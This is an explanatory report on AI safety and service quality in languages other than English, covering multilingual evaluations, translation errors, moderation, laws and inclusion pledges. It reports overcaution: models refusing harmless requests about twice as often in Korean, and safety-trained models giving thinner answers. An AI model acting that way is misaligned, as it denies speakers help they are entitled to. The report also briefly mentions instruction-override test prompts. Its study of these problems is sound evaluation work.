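AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom have run joint tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions, and used them to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgements.

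Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Every language scored within about 10% to 15% of English. But the two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a team can't assume that one model's safety record in a language holds for another model. English also wasn't always the safest language, since on privacy it scored about 8 points below the best other language with one model and 14 points below with the other.

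The judge model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Usually the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model being tested explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it helped him go ahead. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the same exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, noted such disagreements in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

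These figures are only indicative, because the institutes ran each language once, had few reviewers and used models that are now old.

The institutes then tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. One agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but the pattern didn't hold for both agents or every kind of task. The test also failed agents that botched a harmless task, which happened about 30% of the time even in English, so many failures were due to incompetence. The two judge models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

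Most low-resource languages can't yet have a test like this, according to *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a joint article by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Korea AI Safety Institute. The article proposes working in stages, in which a model first has to read the script and understand the language, then follow instructions in it, before anyone can properly test its safety. The article reports no experiment, but Vij and colleagues' results fit its argument. Some Telugu answers were gibberish, so reviewers couldn't sensibly call them safe or unsafe.

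*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, 2026) sorts African languages by how ready they are for safety testing, based on their data, benchmark results, number of speakers and national AI policies. This can help testers decide where to start, but people may already be using AI services in languages that aren't ready for testing.

### Harmless questions and thinner answers

A model can also be too cautious. Lee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 1,235 harmful requests in English and Korean, each paired with a harmless request on a similar subject. Some models refused the harmless requests about twice as often in Korean as in English. Most gave less harmful answers to the harmful requests in Korean, but part of that apparent safety came from a greater tendency to refuse.

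A model can reply politely but leave out the useful part, which is harder to count than a refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured this by comparing four open models with versions that lacked their safety training. Each model answered 300 harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in each of six languages: English, Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. Another model chose the more helpful answer in each pair.

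safety cost = share of questions where the version without safety training was more helpful

extra cost = safety cost in the language − safety cost in English

If the judge preferred the version without safety training on 45% of Thai questions and 35% of English ones, safety training would put Thai speakers at a disadvantage of 10 percentage points compared with English speakers.

Making the models safer reduced the usefulness of their answers more in most of the other languages than in English, and many of those languages also gained less protection. Chinese gained nearly as much protection as English but still lost more usefulness in most of the models. On two of the three sets of questions, refusals explained little of the loss. The safer version answered, but with fewer practical steps and less detail. For example, a woman who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous might get a paragraph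 expressing concern that doesn't state the amount.

GPT-4o translated the questions, so some of the extra cost may come from clumsy wording. Using a judge model is less of a problem here because it only compared answers within one language.

### Farming and health advice

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports that the advice service Farmer.Chat has handled more than 1.5 million queries in four countries. In many developing regions, each government farm adviser serves more than 1,000 farmers, which means few users can check what the service tells them.

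Errors in these services often begin when the software transcribes a word incorrectly, as when a Hindi speech recogniser turned "fertilizer" into "food". Farmers who act on the wrong answer can lose their crops. They are unlikely to report the mistake, because the answer sounds confident and they never see the transcript. Researchers found these transcription errors by comparing recordings with transcripts.

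The services that Collis and colleagues followed mostly reason in English and use separate translation programs, which handle farmers' local names for crops, pests and diseases poorly. To improve these programs, the teams collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers. They had validated 76 hours, so checking was again slower than recording.

In health care, a translation error can injure someone. In 2021, Taira and colleagues asked native speakers to check 400 Google translations of instructions for patients leaving an American emergency department. The translations kept the overall meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in an instruction about what to take for pain.

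No patient would act on that, and most would ask what it meant. A wrong dose or a missing "not" is more dangerous because it reads normally. Translation programs have improved since 2021, so the percentages are out of date, but people may also be less likely to check translations when they see fewer obvious errors.

### Asylum papers

In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that an American court had rejected a Pashto-speaking refugee's asylum claim. She had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written application seemed to describe other people with her. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who later reviewed the documents, found that a translation program had changed "I" to "we".

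The refugee suffered the consequences of the error. Because the English was fluent, it looked as though she had changed her story. Nobody found the cause until someone who could read both languages compared the documents.

Long documents make such errors likely even when the program is good. If it translates 99% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that a 100-sentence statement contains no error is

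0.99^100 = 37%

Song and colleagues note that refugees and migrants often use translation tools for medical, legal and job matters. They cite Migrasia, an organisation that has linked unreliable translations to the exploitation of migrant workers.

### Moderating social media posts

Moderators can wrongly remove a harmless post or leave up a harmful one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did both during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Its Oversight Board called for an independent review, and the consultancy BSR published one in 2022. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew. The company had a program to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Palestinians lost posts and audience, and people targeted by hostile Hebrew posts had less protection.

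BSR thought the Arabic program was probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic. The program had learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom didn't know the dialect well, so it probably repeated their mistakes.

Mona Elswah's 2024 study of Maghrebi Arabic, which is spoken in north-west Africa, drew on interviews and a survey of social media users. In the study, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, she found that companies gave Maghrebi moderators posts from across the Arab world, including some in dialects they didn't understand. A company can reduce the resulting errors by assigning posts to reviewers by dialect instead of treating Arabic as one language.

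Weeks before Kenya's 2022 election, the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove submitted 20 advertisements to Facebook containing real examples of hate speech in Swahili and English. Facebook eventually approved all of them, and the groups withdrew them before they ran. If the advertisements had appeared, they would have harmed the ethnic groups they attacked. Because the English advertisements were approved too, the test isn't evidence of a quality gap between the two languages, but it does show that matching the English standard isn't enough when that standard is poor.

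### A weak service or none

Song and colleagues call for measurable thresholds for supporting a language but don't suggest any numbers. A team can estimate one for each task from what a mistake would cost. Count a correct answer as a gain of 1 and a wrong answer as a loss of h, and let p be the share of answers that are correct. If users have no other source of help, the service does more good than harm when

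p > h ÷ (1 + h)

If bad advice about planting dates harms a farmer as much as good advice helps her, h is 1 and the service needs to be right more than half the time. If a mistake about pesticide does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the service needs to be right more than 90% of the time.

The threshold rises when users have something better. Let V be the average benefit they would get without the service:

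p > (V + h) ÷ (1 + h)

Suppose h is 2 and a government adviser is right 95% of the time. For farmers who can easily reach her, V is 0.95 − (0.05 × 2) = 0.85, and a service that takes her place would need to be right more than 95% of the time. If only one farmer in ten can reach her, V falls to 0.085 and the threshold to about 70%. A Chichewa service that gives usable answers 76% of the time would help farmers in the second situation but harm those who can easily reach the adviser.

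A serious weakness of the calculation is that it lets many small gains outweigh one person's ruin. A family that loses its harvest can't live on its neighbours' better yields. Where a mistake could kill someone or send them back to danger, the team should set the threshold higher than the formula does, or have a person check every answer. The team should also ask likely users how bad each kind of mistake would be, since they know how a lost crop or a wasted trip to the clinic would affect them.

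For asylum papers, a program should produce only a draft, which a qualified translator then checks. If a refugee can't find a translator before the deadline, a machine translation is probably better than no application. She should label it as a machine translation and attach the original so that a later reader can trace any discrepancy. In content moderation, a weak filter can do less damage if it sends suspect posts to a reviewer who knows the dialect instead of deleting them.

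A team can also offer part of a service. It might answer Chichewa questions about weather and market prices automatically, but respond to questions about pesticide doses with recorded answers that an agronomist has approved and a Chichewa speaker has read aloud.

People can still use a language that a service doesn't officially support, because a general-purpose model will try to answer almost anything. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of testing: full coverage for priority languages, basic coverage for others, and a minimum level of safety testing for low-resource languages. A service could tier its support for users in the same way. If someone writes in Kanuri and the service can't help, it should say so in a message that a Kanuri speaker wrote in advance, with a phone number for urgent cases.

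### What users need once it is running

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives users nothing to act on. A Chichewa health service could say, "This service sometimes confuses the names of medicines. Ask a nurse before you give a dose to a child." It should say this aloud when callers ask about a dose. Even a good notice is little help to a mother who lives a day's walk from the nearest nurse, so the team can't use it to excuse a service that falls below the threshold.

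Users also need to be able to change language at any point without losing the conversation. One agent that Seah and colleagues tested answered Telugu tasks in the wrong language about half the time. A bilingual user might want to read a drug's name in English and hear the rest in Hindi. The service can let users switch with a button on a screen or a simple spoken command over the phone.

Some conversations should go straight to a person. The team should choose them by subject, such as poisoning, domestic violence or a legal deadline, as well as by how confident the model seems, because even the worst errors can be fluent. If a service has 2,000 conversations a day and passes on 3% of them, its staff will handle 60. At ten minutes each, that is ten hours of work a day, so the service needs at least two people who speak the language. A team that can't pay them shouldn't cover those subjects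 in that language. Outside working hours, the service should give the number of an open clinic or hotline where someone speaks the language.

Users must be able to complain in their own language, and by voice if the service uses voice. Complaints should reach someone who can restore a post, correct a record or contact a farmer who got the wrong advice. A language group may file few complaints only because its speakers couldn't work out how to complain, so the team should compare complaint rates between languages and phone some users who never complained.

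It should also track how often people in each language rephrase a question, switch to English or give up halfway. Each week, speakers of each language should read a random sample of conversations, with users' permission, and look for harmful answers, thin answers and needless refusals. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting safety results separately for each language.

The team should repeat its safety tests whenever the supplier changes the model. If Chichewa answers about pesticides fall below the threshold, staff should be able to turn off that subject in Chichewa the same day and send callers to a person, while the rest of the service keeps running.

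## What laws and public commitments require

Few laws would require a team to turn off its AI service's pesticide answers in Chichewa, even if they were unsafe, so a team that does so is usually acting on its own judgement. Many governments and companies have promised to include more languages in AI, but most of these promises carry no penalty if broken.

A hypothetical hospital service for speakers of Darija (Moroccan Arabic) illustrates what the different rules require. Patients describe their symptoms by voice or text, and the service ranks the patients by urgency for the emergency department. It also translates their written discharge instructions. A company sells the service to one hospital in Marseille and another in New York.

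### Declarations that bind no one

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO (2021), the UN agency for education, science and culture, asks governments to promote access to AI "with locally relevant content and services". It encourages them to study how automated translation and voice assistants affect language, because these tools could cause endangered languages and local dialects to disappear as people use them less. It also calls for AI ethics courses in local languages, recommendation systems that make local content easier to find, and respect for Indigenous peoples' control of their data.

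Governments apply UNESCO's recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and its passages on language set no quality level or deadline. UNESCO also assesses how ready countries are to follow the recommendation, but Stanford HAI reports that the United States, China and much of Western Europe have not taken part. The countries whose companies build most of the leading models have therefore had the least scrutiny. They may not have taken part because UNESCO designed the assessment for countries at an earlier stage.

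The hospital service could ignore the recommendation without breaking any law. Under one passage, though, developers from countries with ethical standards for AI, including companies like the service's maker, should keep to those standards when they sell to countries without them.

The UN's Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024, is also non-binding. UN DESA's *Mind your language* describes how its wording on language came about. La Francophonie, an organisation of 93 French-speaking states and governments, began lobbying in 2023, largely through a group of French-speaking ambassadors at the UN. Early discussions had treated language as a minor part of accessibility. Portuguese- and Spanish-speaking groups joined the campaign, and the United States supported it. The final text explicitly recognises cultural and linguistic diversity, but it does not address the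 dominance of English in training data or mention UNESCO's convention on cultural diversity.

This account relies on Joseph Nkalwo Ngoula, La Francophonie's digital policy adviser, who had reason to present the campaign as a success. He took Google's addition of 110 languages to its translation program in 2024 as a sign that companies were listening. But Google had announced in November 2022, before the campaign began, that it planned to support 1,000 languages, so the Compact can't have prompted that plan.

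In November 2025, UNESCO published a roadmap on multilingualism and language technology. The American Translators Association reports that a consultation for it drew just over 100 responses from governments, academics, companies and language communities in 53 countries. UNESCO said it would follow the roadmap with an action plan covering specific steps and how to monitor them. The hospital service would have no obligations under the roadmap until governments adopt such steps.

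Declarations like these can still be useful. A language council can quote one when asking a ministry for money, and researchers can check which governments have kept its promises by turning each one into a question.

### Europe's duty to use suitable data

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to imposing a legal duty to use suitable language data. Under Article 10(4), developers of high-risk systems must use data that takes account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower).

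Systems that rank emergency patients are on the Act's high-risk list, so the rule would cover that part of the service in Marseille. The company would need data on how Darija speakers there describe pain, including how they mix in French or type in Latin letters. Ordinary web text would be a poor source for this, since very little of the text labeled Moroccan Arabic in FineWeb2 is genuine.

The duty has a large gap. It applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", so the Act regulates the quality of a service only in the languages a company chooses to serve. The company could state that its service is for French speakers and leave out Darija. The hospital would then be misusing the service if it used it for Darija speakers, but nothing in Article 10 would require anyone to build a version that works for them.

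It also does not apply to most services. A farm advice chatbot would not normally be high-risk. Programs that help officials decide asylum claims are listed as high-risk, but an introductory passage of the Act gives "translation of initial documents" as an example of preparatory work that can be exempt. A translation program that changed a refugee's "I" to "we" could therefore be exempt, even though the error might decide her case.

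None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The amendments kept Article 10(4), so the company has 16 more months to comply with the same rule.

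For systems tied to regulated products, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

Another amendment makes it easier to test for bias. Developers may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when synthetic or anonymised data isn't enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The company could use such data to check whether its service underrates the urgency of Moroccan patients' symptoms. This permission also covers developers of AI systems that aren't high-risk, but they have no duty to look for bias.

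### Counting moderators by language

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year how many people moderate content in each official language of the member states. The platforms must also report these moderators' linguistic expertise and the accuracy of their automated moderation in each language. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaching other transparency duties under the act.

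The law requires platforms to disclose how many moderators they have for each language but doesn't set a minimum, so a platform can report a poor figure every year without breaking this rule. In its first report, in 2023, X listed a single moderator for Dutch, which has more than 20 million speakers. Disclosure can still embarrass a company into hiring, and it gives regulators something to ask about.

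The reporting rule also covers only the official languages of member states. Arabic is not one of them, so a platform doesn't have to report how many of its moderators understand Darija, although France alone has many speakers. The figures would not include the moderators Elswah interviewed, who received posts in Arabic dialects they didn't know. A careful platform could report moderator numbers for every language its users write in, and break Arabic down by dialect.

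This rule would not apply to the hospital service, because it is not a large platform. If its patients complained about it on Facebook in Darija, Meta would not have to disclose whether anyone there could read their posts.

### American rules on translation

American law gives no general right to service in one's own language. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court applied it to a San Francisco school district that had given many Chinese-speaking pupils no help with English. In 2000, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to make their services, and those they funded, accessible to people with limited English.

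The federal government has since retreated from that policy. In March 2025, President Trump declared English the official language and revoked Clinton's order, though agencies may still offer other languages. In July 2025, the Justice Department told agencies to cut back non-essential multilingual services and pointed to translation technology as a cheaper way to communicate across languages. That December, it dropped its regulations against policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, a change that affects bodies it funds, such as police forces. This matters because organisations rarely neglect a language on purpose.

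Health care has a more specific rule. The health department's 2024 regulations under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act apply to providers that take federal money, including nearly every hospital. When a hospital uses machine translation, "the translation must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" if the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex or technical.

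In New York, the service could therefore draft a patient's instructions in Darija, but a qualified translator would have to check them before the patient relied on them. Such a check would have caught the Armenian instructions that replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile". The hospital must also take reasonable steps to give each patient with limited English meaningful access to care, for example by providing an interpreter while the patient describes symptoms. It can't avoid this duty by buying a service that leaves out Darija, because the duty applies whatever language the patient speaks. In this respect, the American rule protects speakers of small languages better than the AI Act.

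The March 2025 order didn't repeal these health regulations, but the health department can rewrite them, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on this description. The rule's effect also depends on enforcement. A patient who gets an unchecked translation may not know that anyone should have checked it, and the department that enforces the rule is now part of a government that wants fewer multilingual services.

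### How many countries have rules

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares AI policy around the world. The center hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to gather evidence and based its questions partly on UNESCO's recommendation. It released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*.

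*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, by the Global Center on AI Governance, reports that only 47 countries (35%) have a framework that addresses cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, while 52 (39%) have government-led initiatives, such as funding for local-language technology. Few require developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions.

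Here, "framework" includes strategies and guidelines as well as laws. Of 215 recent AI frameworks on all subjects, 164 are non-binding. In the 39 African countries, the researchers found 170 cases of a framework covering one of the index's topics. Only 21% of these are legally enforceable, or about 36 cases, which is fewer than one per country. Worldwide, the researchers found evidence that governments were carrying out the framework in only 55% of the cases where one existed.

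The figures cover November 2023 to September 2025, so they don't reflect the later delay to the EU's rules. They also measure what governments do rather than how well services work, so they don't show whether a country has good local-language tools. Stanford HAI reports that the first edition, whose data ended in early 2024, found universities, advocacy groups and other non-state bodies active on this subject in 39% of African countries, while only 7% had government programmes.

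Governments may have good reasons to spend money instead of imposing legal requirements. If Malawi required every chatbot to work in Chichewa, a foreign company might stop offering its service there. A requirement is more realistic when the government is the customer, because it can refuse to buy a health service that fails a test in the languages its patients speak.

### A promise to 3.4 billion people

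The largest voluntary commitment came on 21 September 2026. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, by its count, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, the World Bank, UNICEF, Masakhane, Karya and Lelapa AI. The list does not include Meta, which built the Omnilingual speech recogniser, or any of the Chinese companies whose open models many small teams adapt.

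The signatories' goal is that within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages "will be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice". They agreed to work in four areas:

- shared language data under open licences
- benchmarks and other assessments that track progress
- models and applications that any developer can use
- safe delivery that protects privacy, consent and data sovereignty

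The first and last of these can conflict. A community that follows the CARE principles may restrict its recordings. The commitment doesn't specify whether restricted recordings would count towards the shared data or who would pay to collect them.

Reaching 3.4 billion people in five years means adding an average of 680 million a year. The signatories consider this feasible because they think the barrier "is no longer the technology" but a decision to invest. That is too optimistic for many smaller languages, in which speech recognition and translation are still poor. More money would help improve both, but developers would still need time to collect recordings and learn what works. The commitment acknowledges that people also need electricity, connections and cheap devices.

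The coalition gave itself a year, until about September 2027, to settle its structure and governance. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments, and the foundation may "nudge" partners to fill gaps. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic admitted to the reporter that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

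### What "able to use" would have to mean

The commitment comes closest to a definition when it calls for AI to work well enough for speakers "to accomplish what matters to them". This is a good aim because it starts from people's needs, but nobody can measure it until the coalition decides whose needs count, which tasks to include and how well AI must perform them.

A weak definition would make the goal easy to meet. According to UN DESA, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2025 that half a billion people spoke the 110 languages Google had added to its translation program. If the coalition counted every speaker of an added language, seven additions of that size would pass 3.4 billion, even if the translations were poor. The table shows how the count for an invented language with 20 million speakers changes as each row adds a condition to the definition.

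| Condition | People counted |
|---|---|
| A company lists the language | 20 million |
| They can get to a phone with a signal | 12 million |
| The service understands their dialect when they speak | 8 million |
| Its answers are good enough for the tasks they need | 3 million |

Only the last figure matches the commitment's aim. To calculate it, the coalition would first have to publish the list of languages behind the 3.4 billion, the number of speakers it assumes for each, and whether that number includes second-language speakers. It would then need to record how well today's services work in each language, because otherwise signatories could take credit for people whom existing services already reached.

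The test tasks should come from speakers of the language. The foundation's own Goalkeepers report, according to ABC News, warns that if a pregnant Malawian woman says her water has broken, a model could misinterpret this as meaning she has thrown away water. A useful Chichewa test would therefore include messages to a midwife, spoken by women from several districts, and a model would pass only if its advice was safe to follow.

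Some communities will want less than a full AI service. Shortly before the commitment, the Coalition on Digital Impact, one of the signatories, published *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026), which lets communities set their own goals, from making a language searchable online to supporting advanced applications. Respecting these choices is right, but it complicates the count of people who can use AI by voice. If a community asks only for search and gets it, the coalition should report that as a different kind of success and not add the community's members to that total.

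Finding someone independent to check the results will be hard, because many of the organisations best able to do it are signatories. They include AI4Bharat, which runs a public ranking of models in Indian languages; Masakhane, whose researchers have long built tests for African languages; and Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's foreign ministry, which fund the Global Index. The coalition could reduce the conflict of interest by having speakers with no stake in the outcome grade the answers, and by publishing the results for every language, including those in which models fail.

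So far, the signatories have promised to report on progress "as we achieve milestones", which doesn't commit them to report missed ones. Each chooses what to contribute, and the commitment sets no minimum and no penalty. A company that added no languages by 2031 would at most have to explain why, if someone asked.

Some signatories could use their contracts to make parts of the promise binding. The World Bank, UNICEF and the Gates Foundation pay for many of the services that poor people use. They could withhold a supplier's final payment until its service reaches an agreed score in each language, as graded by local speakers. A supplier that failed in Chichewa, for example, would lose that payment, a larger penalty than most of the world's AI laws would impose.

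## Criticisms of inclusion as a goal

The organisations that promised AI to 3.4 billion people assume it will make those people better off. Some critics argue that the push to add languages produces bad tools, serves companies and governments more than speakers, or repeats a colonial habit. Others think the money would do more good spent on English lessons or power lines.

### Long lists and poor quality

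In 2022 Meta released NLLB-200 ("No Language Left Behind"), a translation model for 200 languages, and said it supported 55 African languages "with high-quality results". *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru, 2023) checked that claim for four of the African languages. About half the sentences in the Amharic training data came with a web address. Eight websites supplied a fifth of those sentences, and none of them publishes anything written by Amharic speakers, so the text was almost certainly machine-translated.

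They also tested Twi, a language of Ghana with about nine million speakers. The table below gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Khaya is a translator made by Ghana NLP, a local group. Meta's model has two settings for Twi, and the table shows the higher score in each test.

| | English to Twi, everyday | Twi to English, everyday | English to Twi, news | Twi to English, news |
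|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 29.7 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Google Translate | 15.6 | 28.0 | 8.6 | 18.4 |
| Meta's NLLB-200 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 10.3 |

Meta's model did badly on everyday language, which is what most people want translated, though this was a small version and the full model may do better. The paper's broader claim, that large companies' tools are often "provably inferior" to local ones, has weaker support. Google beat Khaya in three of the four tests, and the everyday sentences came from a dataset that Azunre's own group had built.

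The paper's most serious charge is that if funders believe Meta has solved African translation, they will stop paying the local groups still working on it. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for lost funding, and two of its three authors run such groups. Hadgu runs Lesan, a translation start-up, and Azunre runs Ghana NLP. Azunre has a further reason to object, because he says in GRACE's *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre* that Meta built its model partly on Twi data that Ghana NLP had given away.

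A dataset that claims to cover many languages can give researchers a false sense of progress, a problem usually called *representation washing*. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) uses the term this way and reports a hand check of 205 collections, in which 87 were less than half usable and 15 contained no usable text. One set of translations listed 48 sign languages, but its "Zambian Sign Language" was English text paired with copies of itself.

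Such failures stay hidden because most quality checks give every sentence equal weight. In Google's mC4 collection, 93% of all sentences were acceptable, but the average language scored only 72%. English and a few other large languages supplied most of the sentences, and their text was nearly perfect. Kreutzer and colleagues also warn that when a model trained on bad text fails, researchers may decide that the language itself is too hard and give up on it.

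The best reply to these criticisms is that a rough tool can still help someone who has no other, and that a Twi speaker gains from a good translator no matter who made it. Kreutzer and colleagues ask developers to document the faults in noisy text collections and to hold back only those with almost nothing in the right language.

This criticism accepts inclusion as a goal but objects to how companies measure it. A team that agrees would publish a score for each language instead of a total, and would pay a local group to decide when the service works well enough in a language to list it. The team could also buy from local suppliers. *Huniki Federation*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, describes the institute's plan to let small language start-ups share data and sell through a single interface, so that a customer who needs ten languages doesn't have to go to one large company.

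### New markets and easier surveillance

Chair, the head of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, explains the sudden interest in African languages by saying, "Follow the money." She said in February 2026 that companies ignored these languages while they saw no profit in them, and that "linguistic diversity" became a hot topic once the market opened up. She asks whether the people who supply the recordings will also build the products. She also worries that groups with years of experience will miss the meetings where others set the rules, because they can't get a visa in time or afford the flight.

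A company that seeks profit can be expected to stop adding languages when the remaining ones have too few paying customers, though the profit motive doesn't make its product bad. Public money should therefore go mainly to those remaining languages, and a funder that subsidises a company to add a profitable language is probably wasting that money.

Chair's other, more serious warning is that once software understands a language, states and companies can monitor what its speakers say. Some of the countries where projects are collecting speech have weak data protection laws. The clearest case is in China. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by ASPI, an Australian think tank partly funded by the country's defence department, has a section on the use of language models to monitor public opinion in ethnic minority languages. According to KION, an American broadcaster, the report found that state-backed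 Chinese companies are building models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to improve "monitoring and controlling communications in those languages".

Speech recognition greatly reduces the staff needed to monitor phone calls. To listen to 1,000 hours of calls a day, a police force would need roughly 125 people who speak the language, working eight-hour shifts. The simpler of the African speech recognisers that Olufemi and colleagues tested processes recordings four times faster than real time on one processor thread. Eleven threads, fewer than many desktop computers have, could process all 1,000 hours in a day. The recogniser gets about a third of words wrong, which rules it out for medical advice, but the police could still use it to flag calls that seem to mention a particular name.

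The main reply comes from Chair herself, who says that speakers of neglected languages have always wanted recognition for them and fought to build datasets when nobody would pay. She wants African companies and communities to own more of what this work produces, and she continues to do the work. Leaving a language unreadable to software also fails to protect people. When Meta had no program to detect hostile speech in Hebrew, the targets of that speech suffered.

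A charity that declined to build a Uyghur health service would not protect Uyghurs from surveillance, because the Chinese state can pay for its own tools. A poorer government might not be able to, and a free, accurate speech recogniser could let it afford mass monitoring for the first time. Developers who release speech models openly should take that possibility more seriously than most do.

In most places, the danger is a reason to change the design. A service can process speech on the phone itself if the phone is powerful enough, delete recordings once it has answered, and store transcripts without phone numbers. A licence that forbids surveillance, like Te Hiku Media's, may restrain a company but will hardly restrain secret police. Where a government is persecuting a language's speakers, a team may have to decide not to collect their speech at all. In those places, the criticism is a sufficient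 reason not to include the language, at least in services that store what people say.

Chair also warns that favouring some languages can worsen political tensions. A team that launches in two of a district's three languages should explain publicly why it chose them and when it will reconsider the third.

### Raising every language to the standard of English

Steven Bird spent decades building technology for endangered languages before he came to think that much of it was misguided. In 2019 he attended Language Technologies for All, a conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. The invitation warned that languages without such technologies "will be less and less used". But Bird (2020) writes in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* that Lorna Williams of the Lil'wat First Nation in Canada asked the 300 delegates to work out how her people could maintain their languages in their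 own ways. At a meeting in Australia two years earlier, Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, had won applause for saying that reviving a language should happen "on land" before "online".

Bird accuses technologists of treating languages as raw material. In one of his examples, a speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations of a language but didn't want the linguist's dictionary or transcripts, or any contact with speakers. The scientist wanted to show that software could work out the language unaided. Bird adds that after 25 years of recording endangered languages, there is little evidence that the recordings have done much to save any.

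Bird's 2022 paper also criticizes the field's vocabulary, describing a "poverty-conscious" approach that defines each language by what it lacks compared with English. He quotes a researcher who finds it ridiculous to put Tamil, with 75 million speakers and an ancient literature, under the same "low-resource" label as Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) compares the better-supplied languages to the tortoise in the Greek puzzle, whose head start means that Achilles never catches up. The "low-resource" label fairly describes how much data a language has, but it becomes misleading when people use it to describe what the speakers need.

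Bird (2024) argues in *Must NLP be Extractive?* that what speakers need depends on what they use each language for. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language.) The paper separates about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spellings and a place in schools and government, from some 6,500 that are mainly oral. Speakers of an oral language use it with their families and on their land, and ask an elder when they want to know something. They switch to a contact language to deal with a bank or a hospital, so Bird thinks speech recognition and translation should be built for contact languages. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) likewise argues that technologists should care as much about the varieties that Indigenous people speak now as about ancestral languages.

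Bird's experience in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, suggests what people might want for their local language instead. His early attempts to collect data there failed, and Bird (2022), in *Multiword Expressions and the Low-Resource Scenario*, says he found no obvious role for speech recognition or translation. In a settlement of about 50 people, he noticed that residents liked to show newcomers around. He recorded eight of them giving the same 18-stop tour in Kunwinjku and paid them for it. The recordings total an hour and 41 minutes and make sense only to someone standing at the right spot. They leave things out on purpose so that the listener has to ask a local.

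People who had avoided his earlier projects were eager to join this one. Many were glad that it involved no writing, because a new standard spelling had made them afraid of getting words wrong.

One settlement can't show what the speakers of 6,500 languages want, and the only account of the project's success is Bird's. Chair has met young people elsewhere who are keen to record their languages. Bird's division is also a weak objection to many of the services developers are building now, since Chichewa, Hausa, Odia and isiXhosa all have standard spellings and a public role. It applies mainly to the last several hundred languages in a model said to cover a thousand or more. Even there, it depends on people being able to manage in the contact language, which those with the least schooling often can't.

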